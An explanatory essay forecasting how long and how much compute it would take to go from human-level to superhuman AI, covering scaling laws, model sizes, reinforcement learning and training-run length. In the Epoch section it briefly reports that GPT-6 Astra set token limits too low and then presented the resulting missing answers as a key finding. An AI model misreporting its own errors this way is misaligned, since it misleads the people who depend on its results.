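# From human-level AI to superhuman AI by scaling: how long it would take and what it would cost

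## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs most intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far better at almost all such tasks than the best humans or large groups of experts. Most forecasts in the field are about the year AGI will arrive. A separate question is how long it would then take to get from AGI to ASI, and who would pay for the work in between.

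In the scenario, a developer has trained an agent (a model that works through a task on its own over many steps) that does general intellectual work about as well as an ordinary person. The agent is expensive to run. To get a better model, the developer builds a larger one and trains it for longer, as AI companies have done for years. This next model is the successor. The interval is the calendar time between the first human-level agent and the first superhuman system, and it may include one successor or several.

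A forecaster of this scenario wants to know how many months or years the interval will last, and what the first agent's finances will look like during it. Those finances include what the agent's work sells for, what that work costs to produce, and whether any money is left for the successor. An agent that earns well can finance a bigger successor sooner, but if it loses money, the developer depends on investors to keep funding the work. The date at which the first agent appears matters mainly because it determines chip prices and the quality of the developer's algorithms at the start of the interval.

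### Size, training and cost

A language model is a neural network, and its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The model reads and writes in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a 75,000-word novel is roughly 100,000 tokens. Training length is the amount of data or experience used to train the model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the training takes. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be two orders of magnitude larger.

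Training length is the number of tokens a model is trained on, which is different from how long the run takes. A cluster of chips that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations a second would finish the run just described in about 140 days. A cluster four times as large would finish it in about 35 days, with the same training length of 20 trillion tokens. A successor with ten times the training length therefore need not take ten times as long to train, provided that its developer has more chips by then.

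Counting raw operations also understates progress, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method needs only a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast effective compute grows. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware rises about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that the true rate could be well above or below this. They also cite a newer estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, which would double the product.

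With effective compute as the yardstick, a first approximation to the interval is a division:

interval in years ≈ orders of magnitude between human and superhuman level ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose a superhuman system needs 1,000 times the effective compute of the first human-level agent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the interval is three years. At 22.5-fold growth, which uses the higher figure for algorithmic progress, it is about 2.2 years. If only hardware and spending improved, it would be a little over five years. The figure of 1,000 is a placeholder, not an estimate. The calculation also assumes that more compute does lead to superhuman ability and that the growth rate stays constant. Growth could slow if money runs short, or speed up if the agents accelerate the research.

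Running cost, or inference cost, is what it costs to use a model after training, per token, per task or per hour of work. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs the customer $12. The developer's own cost may differ, but customers decide whether to buy based on the price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. An expensive human-level agent would likewise sell only where human labour costs even more. How large that market would be was already disputed in 2021.

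### Where the interval starts and where it ends

The size of the gap between human-level and superhuman AI depends on the definitions of both, which vary among forecasters.

Genewein and colleagues set a low bar for AGI and a high one for ASI. Their AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their ASI reliably outperforms a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it works perhaps ten times faster, so it would need a year or less. They compare this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, and a large enough group with no limit on its tools could build an ASI first and hand the problem over to it. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as an ASI once it does as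 well alone as it does together with a large group of humans, but decided against it, partly because it might set the bar much higher.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) largely drops the term AGI as too vague and defines a series of milestones instead. One is top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A higher milestone is ASI, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on some task and the best human 150, an ASI scores 250. This rule is exact only for tasks with a scale on which a given difference in points has a fixed meaning, as in chess ratings. Managing a company or judging a legal argument has no such scale, so the threshold would depend on the scale chosen.

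The group's published figures for the speed of the transition often start from yet another point, the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI project's whole coding staff. Such a system might still be worse than an ordinary person at much other work.

| Definitions | Start of the interval | End of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | Matches the median human on most cognitive tasks | Outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology |
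| AI Futures Project, general ability | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional |
| AI Futures Project, from coding | Replaces the entire coding staff of an AI project | Same as in the row above |

Under DeepMind's definitions, the interval from AGI to ASI includes the climb from the median person to the top expert. That climb is a large part of the human range (the span from a weak human to the best one), and a forecast that starts at TED-AI excludes it. Genewein and colleagues describe a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks as arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. A forecast of one year from TED-AI to ASI and a forecast of four years from AGI to ASI could therefore describe the same future.

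The two endpoints are harder to put in order. DeepMind's seems more distant because it involves a whole organisation of experts, but Genewein and colleagues let a single ASI consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so the number of instances counts towards the threshold. The AI Futures Project's rule compares how well a system does a task with how well an individual does it. If copies of a model cooperate well, a system that satisfies this rule might meet DeepMind's threshold almost at once, but if they hinder one another, it could take years longer.

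Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the end point is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that businesses adopt the machines. These are arrival dates and not intervals, but changing the end point moved the median by 69 years within one survey. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

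### Human level as a period

The forecast starts when AI reaches human level, but that point would be hard to identify even if everyone agreed on the definition, because AI systems are far better at some things than at others. By late 2026 they are superhuman in several fields. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in November Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's general measure of ability.

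Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also tested six models in November on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

In the October round, each of six models had 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about the context that a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. The score was the share of Epoch's quality criteria that the work met, and at 100 percent Epoch would be content to automate the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure,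 because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models under test too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

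Epoch's standard is that of a specialist research institute, however, and a typical person would presumably fail many of the same tasks. The result is evidence that AI does not match professionals across the board, but much weaker evidence that it falls short of the median human, which is where DeepMind's interval begins. Results from freelance work have similar implications. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared the work of AI agents with that of paid professionals on projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. The best agent, Fable 5, did at least as well as the professionals on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test first appeared.

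Even within a single game, whether an AI seems to have reached human level can depend on the difficulty setting. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent of runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. At the hardest setting it wins 17 percent, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players.

People who use the same models disagree about whether the first human-level agent already exists. According to Latent Space, Greg Brockman of OpenAI declared at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that AGI was here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says it is "almost" here. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which is a stricter standard than matching the median human. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet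 W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced what he thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect that flaw.

AI may therefore reach human level over some years rather than on a single date. Uneven abilities also delay the end of the interval, because the usual definitions count AI as human-level when it is competent at *most* tasks, but as superhuman only when it is better than people at *virtually all* of them. A system can meet the first definition while many of its abilities are still weak, and nearly all of those must surpass human level before it meets the second. The interval will be much shorter if we measure it from the point when AI can reliably do everything a person does, because by then it will be far beyond human level in most fields.

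## How do model size and training length change compute and running cost?

A developer who wants to build a superhuman successor to a human-level agent can add parameters, train for longer, or do both. Both changes raise the cost of training, but only adding parameters raises the cost of each token the finished model processes. How much more the successor costs to run than the human-level agent therefore depends largely on how the developer divides the scaling between parameters and training length.

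### The operations behind each token

When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Running the model thus takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training requires the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

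training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

running compute per token ≈ 2 × N

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations according to the first formula, which matches the earlier figure. Running the trained model takes 2 × 10¹² operations per token according to the second. Customers would have to run 60 trillion tokens through the model to use as much compute as training did.

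The formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier text. Attention takes more computation as that text gets longer, so it matters for an agent in the middle of a very long job. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of earlier text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27 percent of the operations per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, even though the new model uses more parameters per token. The reduction comes largely from a form of attention that takes less computation.

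### The compute-optimal split

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most additional compute on size. With ten times the compute, a model should have 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

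loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by too little training. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger N means a smaller D, so reducing one of these terms increases the other. Compute-optimal training uses the N and D that give the lowest total error.

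Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how best to split training compute between model size and training length. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, and the best number of training tokens grew as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. Both should therefore grow roughly as the square root of compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests and cost about a quarter as much to run per token.

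Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. With M for the number of tokens per parameter, D equals M × N, and the training formula becomes 6 × M × N². *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) rearranges it to give both quantities directly:

N = √(compute ÷ 6M)

D = √(compute × M ÷ 6)

At 20 tokens per parameter, the one-trillion-parameter model is exactly compute-optimal. Two larger successors would look like this:

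| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 2 × 10¹² |
| 10 times as much | 3.2 trillion | 63 trillion | 6.3 × 10¹² |
| 100 times as much | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 2 × 10¹³ |

A hundredfold increase in training compute raises the running cost per token tenfold. Under the 2020 scaling law, that cost would rise about thirtyfold, so how affordable the successor is to run depends a good deal on which scaling law is right.

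Better algorithms make the increase smaller still. Suppose the successor needs the 1,000-fold gain in effective compute assumed earlier. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, better algorithms would supply a factor of about 23, and additional training operations would supply the remaining factor of about 43. If the new algorithms leave the best ratio of tokens to parameters unchanged, the operations per token would grow by the square root of 43, or about 6.6 times.

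Larger models are also slower. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* estimates that how fast a model can generate text falls roughly with the square root of its size. A compute-optimal successor with 100 times the training compute would therefore generate text at about a third of the first agent's speed on the same chips.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less fundamental than the square-root rule. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best model size grows in proportion to the bytes of training text, regardless of how many tokens the text is split into. A developer who uses longer tokens should therefore train on fewer of them per parameter. The best token length also falls as training budgets grow, so a model with a larger budget might need more tokens than its predecessor to read the same document.

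### Training a smaller model for longer

Compute-optimal training gives the best model for a training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running it. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model on many more tokens, which is called overtraining. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta's small Llama 3 8B model had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter. That is nearly a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio.

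The loss formula gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff between training compute and running compute. If α and β are both 0.3, which is close to published estimates, a developer using 500 tokens per parameter instead of the optimal 20 would need about 2.1 times the training compute to match the loss of the one-trillion-parameter model. The resulting model would have only 290 billion parameters, so running it would take less than a third as much compute per token. After about 94 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved would exceed the extra compute spent on training. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* implies that the training compute multiple stays roughly constant as compute budgets grow.

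Overtraining looks even better when a model can try a problem several times. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixed the budgets for both training and running, so a smaller model could make more attempts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters, could make about 27 attempts, and succeeded on 49.9 percent of the items. The best model with a conventional ratio had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and succeeded on 27.3 percent. The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks. Under the conventional rule, more training compute sometimes made results worse, because the larger models could make fewer attempts.

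All the models in that experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The scoring also counted a task as solved if any attempt was right, but in practice someone or something has to recognise the right attempt. The result is still relevant to a human-level agent that is already too expensive for many jobs. Its developer could keep the successor at one trillion parameters and use ten times the compute to train it on 200 trillion tokens, leaving the running cost per token unchanged. But the loss in performance from having too few parameters would remain, and at some point only a larger model would reduce it.

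Leading models shrank for a time. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that the largest models after GPT-4 had around 400 billion parameters, probably close to an order of magnitude fewer than GPT-4. OpenAI returned to a very large model with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT model being far larger than the last.

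### Models that use only part of themselves

The formulas above describe dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many subnetworks (the experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so N in the formulas becomes the number of active parameters, but the chips must still hold all 30 billion in memory.

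The published sizes of four large models from 2026 come from *Kimi K3* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4*, Stegmüller (2026), in *Qwen4-Max*, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% |
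| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by the formula takes about 10²⁵ operations. A dense model of the same total size would have taken about 33 times as many operations. V4-Pro has about 20 training tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, and about 670 counting only the active ones, so the rule of thumb does not directly apply to it.

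Recent work suggests that mixtures of experts keep their advantage as models grow. A 2022 study had suggested that the advantage would fade, but Hoffmann and colleagues, who cited it, warned that it had kept the amount of training fixed. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) held the compute per token constant and varied the pool of experts from 2 to 256. Models that activated a smaller share of the pool used their compute more efficiently, and the advantage grew with the compute budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that activating a smaller share lowers the loss at every compute budget, raises the best total size and lowers the best active size. A developer with enough memory can therefore build a better model that also takes fewer operations per token.

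Other design improvements can outweigh the square-root rule within months. The base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, activates 8 or 16 billion parameters and performs about as well as the base version of V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, estimates them from hardware in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026). The fast memory of a few linked racks of chips limits the total number of parameters, because spreading a model over more racks slows it down. The available training compute determines how many of those parameters are active. He estimates that a leading model of 2026 has about 10 trillion parameters in total and 1.3 trillion active, with 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations of training. For 2028 he expects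 240 trillion in total and 7.9 trillion active, with 2 × 10²⁸ operations. These figures are guesses built on many assumptions, but they show how the rule might work in practice.

In this forecast, training compute rises about 15-fold. The square-root rule would give a fourfold increase in active parameters, but Nesov's figures give a sixfold increase, mainly because of a shortage of text. The 2028 model would ideally have about 240 training tokens per active parameter, and with enough text it would need only about 3.7 trillion active parameters. Nesov expects the supply of text to fall short by a factor of 4.5, and the developer to compensate by both reusing text and making the model larger, which would roughly double the operations per token. Cheaper chips would offset some of the increase, and he estimates that the cost of reading a token would rise 3.3-fold overall.

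Hoffmann and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are now entering a period in which they must repeat text, paraphrase it or generate it with other models, and proposes scaling laws for those conditions. A reader of Nesov's post objected on other grounds, citing newer research in which the best number of tokens per parameter rises with scale. If so, the parameter count of compute-optimal models grows more slowly than the square root of compute, which keeps running costs down but uses up text faster. Nesov expects the ratio to stay fairly stable.

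### Reinforcement learning and the length of tasks

After a model is trained to predict text, it goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage takes more compute per token because the model has to generate each token, at about two operations per parameter, and then learn from it, at about six more. The total is about eight operations per parameter if each attempt is used for training only once.

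*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that developers' budgets for reinforcement learning are growing quickly. Its experiments took more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Performance rose along a predictable S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, which was higher for larger models. More reinforcement learning is therefore not a full substitute for a larger model. Researchers disagree about how far additional reinforcement learning can improve performance.

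Training compute depends heavily on horizon length, the amount of work a model does before it is scored. In text prediction the horizon is one token, because the model is scored on every token. An agent that runs a research project might be scored only once, after a million tokens. An attempt of that length takes 8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a dense model with one trillion parameters. The 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations originally used to train the model would cover about 15 million such attempts, or 15 billion attempts at tasks of 1,000 tokens.

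If a skill takes a fixed number of scores to learn, the compute needed grows in proportion to task length. Tasks ten times as long would need ten times the compute, which would add a year to the interval if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If larger models also need proportionally more scores, training compute grows with task length times the square of model size. On a fixed budget, a model trained on tasks 100 times as long could then be only a tenth the size.

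This reasoning probably overstates the cost. A model already knows a great deal from text when it begins reinforcement learning, and practice on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Developers can also score intermediate steps, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trains a single model to imitate them, which provides a training signal at every token. Imitation can pass on an existing skill with little compute, but a model meant to surpass all existing models needs another source of scores. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, already uses reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens, so training at that length is feasible. It is unknown how many attempts of that length a model would need to learn a superhuman skill.

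Reinforcement learning also affects running costs, because it teaches models to reason at length before they answer. The compute for a task is 2 × N multiplied by the number of tokens, and the number of tokens can vary far more than N. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 at several levels of reasoning effort, partly because easy questions do not justify long calculations.

### Thinking longer in place of more training

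A developer who cannot yet afford the successor can let the existing agent think for longer or try more often. If an agent solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent with a 0.1 percent chance needs about 2,300. Repetition helps only if the agent has some chance of success and the developer can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business strategy.

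A long chain of reasoning can do more than repeated attempts, since the model can build on earlier steps and correct mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters, and the larger V4-Pro activates 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash achieves results comparable to Pro's on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. By the formula, Flash takes less compute as long as it uses fewer than 3.8 times as many tokens as Pro. Even with more thinking, Flash still trails Pro on factual knowledge and the most difficult agent tasks.

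Training uses compute once, while longer thinking uses more compute on every task. Suppose the one-trillion-parameter agent needs a million tokens for a job that a successor with ten times the training compute could do in 100,000. The older agent would use 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per job and the successor about 6.3 × 10¹⁷, since each of the successor's tokens takes 3.2 times as many operations. Training the successor would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, which the savings would offset after roughly 900 million jobs. If the older agent needed only three times as many tokens as the successor, it would use less compute however many jobs there were.

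A developer might therefore get some superhuman results before training a superhuman model by spending heavily on a few valuable problems whose answers are easy to check. For routine work, however, Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI systems might need much more compute to run, and that a large share of useful work might require such systems. They expect this especially in competitive fields such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders would both have reason to use as much compute as they could afford.

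## How soon could the successor's training run be carried out?

To train a larger successor, a developer needs electricity, chips and a building to hold them, and has to link the chips into one cluster before training can start. Pretraining, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text, comes next, followed by reinforcement learning, testing and release. A developer who began with an empty site and took these steps one at a time might need three or four years. Companies avoid much of that wait by overlapping the steps.

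### From building site to release

The durations in this table are rough, and construction times vary the most.

| Step | Rough duration | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Power, building and chips | 1 to 3 years for a large new site | Training and selling earlier models |
| Linking and testing the cluster | Weeks to a few months | Building the rest of the site |
| Pretraining | 4 to 9 months | Trial reinforcement learning and tests on unfinished versions |
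| Reinforcement learning | Weeks to several months | Testing; pretraining of the next model |
| Testing | Days to 3 months | Further training |
| Release | Days to weeks | Use inside the company |

Developers order chips while the building is going up, so the waits for power and for chips overlap. Using an existing building saves a lot of time. In 2024 the AI company xAI got its first large cluster running in about four months by putting it in a disused factory in Memphis.

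The pretraining figure is based on better data. Epoch AI collected the training times of 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach 8.6 months around May 2027. A leading run at the end of 2026 would therefore last about seven and a half months. Smaller runs can be shorter, like the 140-day example given earlier.

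Reinforcement learning can be quicker than pretraining. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Two months is too short for a typical pretraining run, so the update probably came from further training of an existing model or from a run that OpenAI had started earlier.

Safety testing has no standard length. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed testing period before a developer's own staff may use a new model, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue during this period, because testers would work on saved copies of the unfinished model.

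Because of these overlaps, the successor may be well under way before anyone agrees that its predecessor has reached human level. A cluster is free for the next pretraining run as soon as the last one ends. If reinforcement learning and testing take another three to six months, and the next run lasts seven and a half, that run is between 40 and 80 percent complete on the day the first model is released. Agreement that the first model has reached human level may take longer still, because people disagree so much about what counts. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. Its Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index that same month.

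How long the successor takes therefore depends on what the developer has in hand when the first agent is recognised:

| State of the successor | Time until it is ready |
|---|---|
| Pretraining finished | About 3 to 6 months |
| Cluster ready, pretraining not started | About 10 to 14 months |
| Needs a site that nobody has begun | About 2 to 4 years |

A successor that arrives within six months can only be as large as the previous year's clusters allowed. If that is large enough to make it superhuman, the interval between human-level and superhuman AI could be very short. If a superhuman model takes 100 or 1,000 times the compute of the human-level one, the developer has to wait for the industry's stock of chips to grow.

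### Turning growth rates into waiting times

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Dividing the logarithm of the increase needed by the logarithm of the yearly growth gives the wait in years:

| Yearly growth | 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (effective compute) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
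| 4-fold (training compute) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 2-fold (training compute, growth halved) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 1.5-fold (flat budget, cheaper chips only) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17 years |

Only the tenfold rate includes better algorithms, so closing a gap in raw operations takes longer than closing an equal gap in effective compute. If budgets stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, a thousandfold increase in operations would take 17 years.

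The fourfold trend describes the largest runs in the industry, and a leading developer's runs can be well below it. According to Anthropic figures relayed in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations, reinforcement learning included. Nesov replied that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. He estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a leading model of 2026. If both figures are about right, some frontier models used less than a tenth of the compute that the largest clusters could supply, and their developers could make one large jump without waiting for new construction.

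A developer can also get a large increase in training compute by reassigning chips it already has, because AI companies do not devote all their compute to the next big model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example in which a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for serving customers, and the rest for safeguards and other research, with 7 percent idle. The capabilities share covers thousands of experiments as well as the final training run.

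Suppose the final run normally gets 15 percent of all the chips. Raising its share to 60 percent would give it four times the compute, the same increase as a year of growth at the usual rate. Giving it every chip would provide 6.7 times the compute, or about 16 months of growth, but later successors would then have to wait for new chips. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the chips may be of different generations and at different sites, and slow connections between sites make it harder to use them for one run.

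Moving chips from customers to the training run reduces income when the developer needs money for the next cluster, and moving them from experiments slows the search for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it roughly doubles during a run of seven and a half months, so a developer who stopped all experiments for that long might start the following model with half the effective compute it could have had. Moving the chips therefore makes most sense for a developer who believes that one more model will be enough.

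### How long should one run last?

A developer could also get more compute from a fixed number of chips by training for longer. But a developer who starts a long run early commits to the chips and methods available then, and a rival who starts later with better ones may overtake it. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a run should last given this tradeoff.

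Suppose the developer must finish by date T and starts at date S. Whatever the run uses improves at a steady rate g until the start and stays the same from then on. The total useful compute is then proportional to:

e^(g × S) × (T − S)

The first factor is how good the chips and methods are at the start, and the second is how long the run lasts. Waiting one more day raises the first factor by a proportion g and cuts the second by a proportion 1/(T − S). As long as the run is longer than 1/g, waiting gains more than it loses. The two effects cancel when T − S equals 1/g, so the best duration is:

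best duration = 1/g

Here g is a continuous rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated that computation per dollar grows at a rate of 0.28, or about 32 percent a year. If nothing else improves, the best length for a run is 1/0.28, or about 3.6 years. Adding their estimate of 0.54 for algorithms raises the rate to 0.82 and shortens the best length to about 1.2 years, which is their headline ceiling of 14 to 15 months. They expected even this ceiling to be too high, partly because the algorithmic estimate was old and came from image recognition.

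Epoch AI has since redone the calculation, assuming that algorithms improve threefold and chips 1.35-fold each year. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 add up to 1.40, so the best run lasts 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best run. At the sixfold rate that Genewein and colleagues mention, the formula gives about 5.7 months.

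This limit is soft. According to the formula, a run half as long as the best one gets 82 percent as much useful compute by the deadline, and a run twice as long gets 74 percent. A developer with a good reason to train for 12 months instead of nine would lose little useful compute.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing changes once the run begins. Developers regularly save the state of a model in training, and they can resume on more or newer chips. If a developer can add chips as its budget grows, a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait. In an addition from May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues calculated that the best duration is 10.2 months if new chips can join mid-run but algorithms are fixed at the start. If the developer could also adopt every new algorithm during the run, the best duration would be near the 3.6-year limit for chips alone. Some improvements, such as better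 training data, are fairly easy to introduce mid-run, but a new network design often means starting again.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory's limits with the lengths of past runs and finds that the runs stayed within all but the shortest limit. But the data do not support the theory's account of how researchers choose a run's length. Developers may keep runs short for more practical reasons. Hardware breaks, and bugs can force them to discard weeks of work. Sevilla and colleagues mention the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose team could not train for more than a day or two at a time because of failures. Uncertainty about future chips and budgets is another reason not to commit a cluster to one run for years.

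Because of the limit on run length, a developer who wants a much larger model will usually wait for a larger cluster instead of running the old one for several years. Three years is long enough for about four nine-month runs in a row, each on more chips than the last.

### What could slow the growth of compute

Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer around 2027, growth would fall from fourfold a year to about 2.5-fold, and a tenfold increase would take 2.5 years instead of 1.7. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites.

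Building faster may be hard. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects have longer lead times (the time between the decision to build and first use). A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a very large site needs land, permits, electrical transformers and its own power supply. Longer lead times also make each decision riskier. With spending growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that needs two years to build must commit to about six times its current budget, and one that needs three years must commit to almost 16 times, before seeing the models that are supposed to justify the expense.

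The first human-level agent might persuade investors to pay for a huge build-out, but because of lead times, most of the new sites would open one to three years later. Until then, the developer would have to rely on clusters ordered before the agent was developed, plus whatever computing capacity it could rent or take from other uses.

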